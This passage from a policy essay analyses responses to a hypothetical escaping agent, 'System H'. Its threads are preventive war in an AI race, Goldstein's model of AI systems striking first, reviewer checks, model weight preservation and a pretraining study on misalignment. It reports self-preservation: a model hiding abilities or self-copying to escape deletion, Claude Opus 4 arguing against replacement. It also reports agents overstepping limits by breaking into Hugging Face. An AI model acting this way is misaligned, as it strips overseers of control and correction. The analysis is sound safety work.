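A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its list of factors that affect the likelihood of an attack: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, its costs, and whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway. An attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Clark (2025), in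 *Import AI 430*, warns that explaining powerful AI to policymakers could therefore make them more likely to attack.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the opposite risk. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war, but they may also underestimate the danger of rogue AI. An analyst writing about H for a defence ministry would be dishonest to leave out the worst case, but should also explain how uncertain that case is and what a rival would do after an attack.

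States can also make an attack less tempting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive AI advantage against them. Even a modest increase in their confidence could be enough to keep them from going to war. If this works, it takes fewer resources than sabotage, but a government would find it hard to prove how it will behave once it has more power than anyone has had before.

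### One company stopping the rest

Some people concerned about AI risk have proposed that the first developer to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force, for instance by hacking into competitors' computers or destroying their chips. They argue that if that developer lets the others continue, one of them will eventually build an AGI that kills everyone.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, accepted both those claims in 2022 but rejected the conclusion because it depends on the developer having to do everything itself. He argued that long before a company has AGI, it will probably have systems surprising enough to convince influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and that those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

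He also thought that merely having such a plan would do harm. Other organisations would not want to cooperate with a company that intended to attack them. Its own staff would come to distrust one another as the company grew. If the company ever became able to attack, it would feel pressure to do so before a competitor could respond. As people changed jobs, competitors would learn of the plan, fear for their safety and race harder. Nobody has tested these predictions, but they are plausible. The attack would also depend on an AGI that might itself be deceptive.

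Critch thought that humanity should develop ways to forcibly disable hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to do it. This division of labour is sensible. Under the plan for H, the developer asks hosting companies to remove copies from their own machines and has no authority to break into those machines itself.

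His hope that evidence would persuade outsiders has been borne out fairly well since 2022, with new laws in California and the European Union. A supporter of forcible action could reply that none of these laws would stop a determined developer, and that MIRI's own researchers see no political will for a worldwide halt. But slow regulation doesn't give a company the right to attack its competitors, and a company that thinks it does should expect them to reason the same way about it.

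### Growing power and the motive to strike first

Goldstein asks when people and AI systems might go to war with each other. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate an opponent's choices, and have roughly human-level power. He argues that such systems are likely enough to worry about, but his predictions apply to H only if H turns out to have those features.

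He uses a standard model in which two sides, A and B, compete for a pot of resources worth 1. They can agree on how to divide it or fight a war, which destroys a share d and leaves the rest to the winner. If A would win with probability p, A's expected payoff from war is p(1 − d) and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d). With even odds and a war that destroys 20%, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting, which helps explain why most conflicts don't end in war.

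Deals break down when power is shifting. Suppose there are two rounds, each with a pot worth 1, and whoever wins a war in the first round keeps what is left of both pots. People have an 80% chance of winning now but only a 30% chance in the second round, because AI systems are improving. (These numbers are invented.)

- If people attack now, they can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28, which leaves the AI systems with 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.32.
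- If people keep the peace, the AI systems can offer them at most the whole of the first pot, worth 1. In the second round the AI systems can push them down to what they would get by fighting then, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The total is 1.24.

People do slightly better by attacking, even though the AI systems have offered everything they have. Both sides would prefer a deal in which people also get 0.4 of the second pot, since people would then have 1.4 in total and the AI systems 0.6. But the AI systems will be stronger by the time the second pot is divided, and nothing can force them to keep that promise.

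Suppose that striking first would raise the AI systems' chance of winning the first round from 20% to 30%. If they expect peace, waiting is worth 0.76 to them and striking first is worth only 0.3 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.48, so they wait. If they expect people to attack, waiting is worth only 0.32, so the expectation of suppression gives them a motive to strike first.

For a single system such as H, striking first might only mean hiding its abilities or copying itself before anyone decides to delete it. If developers delete every system that reaches a certain level of ability, however it behaves, a system with its own goals gains nothing by behaving well. This is a practical objection to suppressing systems for their abilities alone, and it holds regardless of their moral status.

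The objection does not apply to every kind of restriction, and Goldstein himself recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. In the example, people have no reason to attack if their chance of winning in the second round stays above 35%, because 1 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 1.28. A limit on training future systems could keep their chance above that level without threatening any existing system. However, Goldstein points out that an off switch and permission for AI systems to improve themselves would each shift power, so the two sides might find it unusually difficult to compromise on either.

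Goldstein also notes that war is more likely when the two sides disagree about who would win, and that AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure. Better tests would make such disagreement less likely and help a developer decide whether H is dangerous enough to stop.

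## Keeping a contingency analysis from recommending suppression by default

Few analysts who study System H set out to recommend destroying anything. They usually get there in small steps while summarising, as in this invented briefing:

> System H could escape onto computers its developer does not control. When it does, it will copy itself faster than anyone can remove the copies, and hospitals will close. Nothing could be worse. An agent at another company has already copied itself in a test, so we know what these systems want. All agents that can run for a month must therefore be destroyed, and nobody may build another. If we wait for a warning, it will be too late.

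The first sentence is true, but the rest does not follow from it. A reviewer can find the errors with eight checks. The early checks can be done on paper, but the later ones may need new evidence.

### Eight checks for a reviewer

1. Keep the condition in every summary. The briefing goes from "could escape" to "when it does" within a sentence, which turns a possibility into a forecast. Conditional headlines are longer and duller, and some busy readers will skip a warning that starts with "if".

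2. Put recommendations in a separate part with their own evidence. In the briefing, "therefore" joins a description of harm to an order to destroy, with nothing in between about whether destruction would work or who could order it. A separate part makes that gap easy to see. It also takes time and often a second author, because someone who knows how H could spread may know little about regulation.

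3. List the worst cases of suppression too. "Nothing could be worse than that" is easy to believe when H's escape is the only disaster on the page. But a ban could move the work to careless developers, and switching off agents that a hospital relies on could close it as surely as H could. The analyst should use the same boundary for both lists, so that one-in-a-million wars are left out if one-in-a-million escapes are. This nearly doubles the work, and it gives opponents of any restriction some frightening stories to quote.

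4. Ask for evidence about the particular system. The briefing uses one company's agent to condemn everybody's, and infers what they all "want" from a single test. Good tests take weeks, and the developer controls access to the system and may have reasons to stall. The reviewer should therefore set a deadline and treat a refusal to allow testing as a reason for more caution.

5. Prefer the least restrictive action that works. This catches a jump to destruction when a sealed network would prevent the same harm. The words "that works" matter, because a mild measure that fails protects nobody. Narrow rules are also easier to evade. If the law bans agents that run for a month, someone will sell one that runs for 29 days.

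6. Prefer reversible actions. If investigators find in March that a faulty script caused the copying, the developer can restart an agent it stored in January, but not one it deleted. The developer has to pay to store and guard the agent in the meantime, and a thief might still get it.

7. Set an expiry date. "Nobody may build another" would still apply after someone had learned to build H safely. An expiry date makes supporters argue their case again with newer evidence. The drawback is that a restriction might lapse because the legislature was busy, while the danger remained. If a lapse would be dangerous, the date should force a decision instead of ending the restriction automatically.

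8. Name the finding that would justify going further. The briefing's last sentence treats every warning as useless, so no test result could make its author more or less worried. Naming a finding in advance also catches the opposite error, in which officials take a small first step and never strengthen it when bad news arrives. The risk is that a developer who knows which finding matters will train its model to pass that test without making it any safer.

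### The briefing rewritten

Suppose the agent in the test is the earlier example that copied itself in 3 of 100 trials. The briefing might then read:

> *Assessment.* If 20 copies of an agent like System H were running at five outside hosts, at least one would probably still be running a week later, and it could interrupt hospital services. We do not know whether anyone will build H, or whether it would try to escape. A weaker existing agent copied itself in 3 of 100 trials in which testers had told it to finish its task at all costs. *Recommendation.* Its developer should keep it on a sealed network for 90 days while outside testers repeat the trials without that instruction. This would contain any copies, and customers would lose only the tasks that need internet access. We considered deleting every agent that can run for a month. That would protect people better if other agents share the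 fault, but we have no evidence that they do. Deletion would also remove some agents that hospitals already use, and the work might move to developers with weaker security. The containment order should lapse after 90 days unless the regulator renews it and gives reasons. If the agent copies itself without the instruction, and looks for new routes when testers block the old one, we will recommend suspending it completely and testing all similar agents.

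The new version is much longer and will alarm fewer people, which is a disadvantage for an official competing for a minister's attention. But the minister can now see what to do immediately and what would change the advice.

### When a warning may never come

These checks allow restriction, even severe restriction, but require someone to argue for it. The case for halting large training runs before they start does fairly well on several of the checks, though it still lacks a stated result that would end the halt.

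An advocate of early action could object that the checks favour delay. If H would give no sign before doing harm, a reviewer who asks for evidence prolongs the exposure by waiting for something that will never come.

The review usually causes little delay. Suppose agents like H have a 3% chance each year of doing harm without warning. A two-week review adds a risk of about 0.03 × 14 / 365, or 0.12%. If the harm would lose 800 points, as in the earlier payoff table, the expected loss from the delay is about 0.9 points. A mistaken ban loses 59.7 points, so the review is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1.5% chance of preventing one. An official who still thinks two weeks is too long can seal the agent's network today and finish the review afterwards, because a reversible step needs less evidence.

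The objection is stronger against the fourth check. If tests cannot tell a dangerous system from a safe one, nobody will have evidence about the particular system, and a reviewer who insists on it has decided the question in advance. In that case, the reviewer should accept evidence that the tests would fail, such as dangerous models that testers had passed as safe. It is possible to supply such evidence, though harder than asserting that "it will be too late".

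A reviewer should also put the same questions to anyone who recommends going ahead. Asking these questions only about restrictions would favour whoever wanted to build. A claim that a model is safe to release needs evidence about that model, and a developer cannot take back weights it has published.

### Barak's case for narrow measures

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, holds a view close to the one behind these checks. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay he published in a personal capacity on 13 July 2026, he accepts that AI needs safety restrictions but wants them aimed at "specific measurable risks, rather than broad restrictions motivated by hypothetical risks".

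His main reason is that preventing one disaster can help cause another. Allowing only trusted users to have powerful models may stop some terrorists, but it also gives those users power over everyone else. In a scenario he sketches, job losses have already turned the public against AI when a terrorist group uses it in a serious attack. The American government panics and keeps all new models from general release, so only the developers and the security services can use the best ones. China starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

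This story is unlikely to happen as told because so many things have to go wrong, and Barak offers it only as a rough outline. It is still a good example of a worst case for restriction, which the third check requires. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) also treats stability among competitors as a precondition for people and AI to coexist.

Barak concludes that a verified pause should be one of the options and that people should study how to verify it. He points out that a pause could cover anything from training bigger models to running existing ones, and that the effects would differ. If companies stopped training but kept selling, they might fight even harder for customers. He is most persuaded by the argument that a pause would let safety research catch up. He is less sure that governments would use the time to adapt, since they reacted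 quickly to Covid-19 but slowly to climate change. A pause might also protect today's leading companies from competition, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured states that had already tested weapons.

Barak thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may cheat at a task or pursue it too eagerly, but do not secretly work towards an unrelated goal. If so, developers can use AI systems to monitor one another without expecting them to conspire. Barak does not claim to have proved this, and he accepts that more capable models might behave differently. Much of his position depends on getting a warning if they do, and he expects careful monitoring during training to provide it.

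His essay appeared two days after OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face and six days before OpenAI noticed. The agents' conduct may fit his description of a model that pursues its task too eagerly, but OpenAI's delay in noticing counts against his confidence in warning signs.

Some serious risks are also hard to measure. Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will be a combination of smaller problems, such as inequality, distrust and lesser accidents, and he says this outcome is hard to predict. Narrow measures against measurable risks would do little about it. For this outcome, he relies on making society more resilient by improving oversight of government and spreading the economic benefits. Preferring narrow measures is a reasonable starting point, but a risk that nobody can measure yet may still be large.

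### Pausing or deleting a system that may have interests

Another reason to prefer reversible actions is that some AI systems may have, or may come to have, interests that matter morally for the systems' own sake. Nobody knows whether H would have such interests. Deleting it would destroy property and evidence if it has none, but might be something like killing if it does. A developer that pauses and stores H can still correct its mistake when people know more.

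In a 2025 paper, the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims concluded that there is a moderately strong tension between AI safety and AI welfare. Safety researchers confine AI systems, deceive them in tests, watch them, alter them and shut them down, all of which would raise serious ethical questions if done to people. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, calls identifying this tension the field's sharpest conceptual contribution. The tension does not by itself make confinement wrong, since people accept quarantine for human beings who have done nothing to deserve it. Long, Sebo and Sims recommend looking for measures that serve both aims. One fairly inexpensive measure is to store a system instead of deleting it.

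*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) very tentatively suggests that developers of the most advanced AI systems keep enough information to rebuild them later. Ideally, they would store the system's full state at the moment it stops. The next best option is to store what is needed to recompute that state exactly, such as the trained model, its training data and every input it received. Failing that, they would store enough to make a close copy. Bostrom and Shulman think perhaps 0.1% of the budget would be reasonable for storage, which is £10,000 for a developer that spends £10 million running H. After a month of work, H might also have notes and memory files that its weights do not contain, so the developer should store those too.

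Storing a system lets a developer deal with the danger first and fairness later. Bostrom and Shulman accept that dangerous AI systems may need close surveillance and that society may have to regulate their creation. They add that society may owe such systems compensation for the restrictions once the danger has passed. This approach suits an emergency because the duty security manager can stop H without first determining whether it is conscious.

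Anthropic made a promise along these lines in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). It committed to keeping the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, though it does not promise to act on them. Mowshowitz said in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

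Anthropic's reasons for storing old models include safety, users who value them, research on them, and the models' welfare, which it calls the most speculative. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means but turned to worse ones when it had no others. A system that expects to be stored instead of deleted may have less reason to resist, which would weaken the motive to strike first that Goldstein describes.

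The promise to preserve weights might not cover a model that its developer stopped during testing, as might happen with H, and preserving a model's weights does not mean keeping it running. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) says that the company retired that model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, without promising the same for other models. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page still repeated the commitment to preserve weights.

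Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Anthropic should not have committed to preserving its models' weights. In *On model weight preservation*, he argues that if a model already in use turned out to be extremely good at designing biological weapons, keeping its weights could be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might smuggle them out. He also argues that if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI system, they should not have built that system. A reader of his post suggested a compromise, in which researchers would study the model in an offline vault for a limited time and then delete it permanently.

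The essay *Model weight preservation* finds the security worry fairly convincing and recommends a promise with safety exceptions, which it considers more believable than an absolute one. It also doubts that storage would help the system much. Keeping a model's weights may be like keeping a dead person's DNA, since growing a new person from it would not bring the first one back. Even so, the essay supports a general norm against irreversible actions.

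For H, the developer should store the weights offline by default and require several people to act together to access them. The developer should allow deletion if someone can show that the danger of theft outweighs the loss of evidence and the possible wrong to H. Concern for AI interests does not always count against restriction. Limiting new training does not delete any existing system, and it avoids any risk of mistreating the systems that would otherwise have been built.

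### Threat scenarios as training data

An analyst who has passed all eight checks may still hesitate to publish. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, including stories about dangerous AI. Some researchers fear "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which such text makes the models trained on it more likely to misbehave.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran what they describe as the first controlled study of this idea. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one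 version and well for the other.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful action. In a scenario based on *AI 2027*, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect would spread to new situations.

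| Training text | Harmful choices, matching documents | Harmful choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of bad behaviour raised harmful choices from 45% to 51% in the situations the stories covered and not at all elsewhere. Guessing would produce 50%, so both figures are close to chance. The filtered model gives better evidence that existing discussion of AI does some harm. But the filter flagged about 9% of the main training data, including both neutral discussion and frightening stories, so the experiment does not show which made the difference. Examples of good behaviour had by far the largest effect.

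Developers normally train a model further to make it helpful and safe. After this training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples. The model with extra stories of bad behaviour now did better than the ordinary one, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away. However, some versions that received the bad stories late in training showed a lasting increase in bad behaviour.

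The models were small and well behind the best ones. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs to measure chance variation, and they left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. Choosing between two answers is also very different from working for a month with tools. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes research at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard safety training made a model behave well in chat-like exchanges, but the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks. An agent like H could therefore do well on these questions and still behave badly in its work.

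The results are a poor reason to keep a threat scenario secret. The stories of bad behaviour totalled about 5.5 billion tokens. A 20,000-word report has roughly 27,000 tokens, so matching them would take about 200,000 such reports, and leading models train on far more text. All published discussion of AI together may well have an effect, but one analyst's silence would hardly change it and would deprive planners of something useful.

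Writers can still take some simple precautions. Many of the helpful documents described an AI system that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so a scenario can include the danger and also show good conduct. An analyst could add a version in which H finds an open route to the internet and reports it to the security staff. The case for withholding details is stronger when they concern how developers monitor their systems, because Tice and colleagues warn that a model could learn from them when people are watching. The developer of H can publish that it tests its monitors with planted transfers, but it should keep the timing and design of those tests private. Developers can do more than writers about the rest of the problem because they choose the training text. Adding the good examples to that text lowered average scores on ability tests by at most four percentage points.
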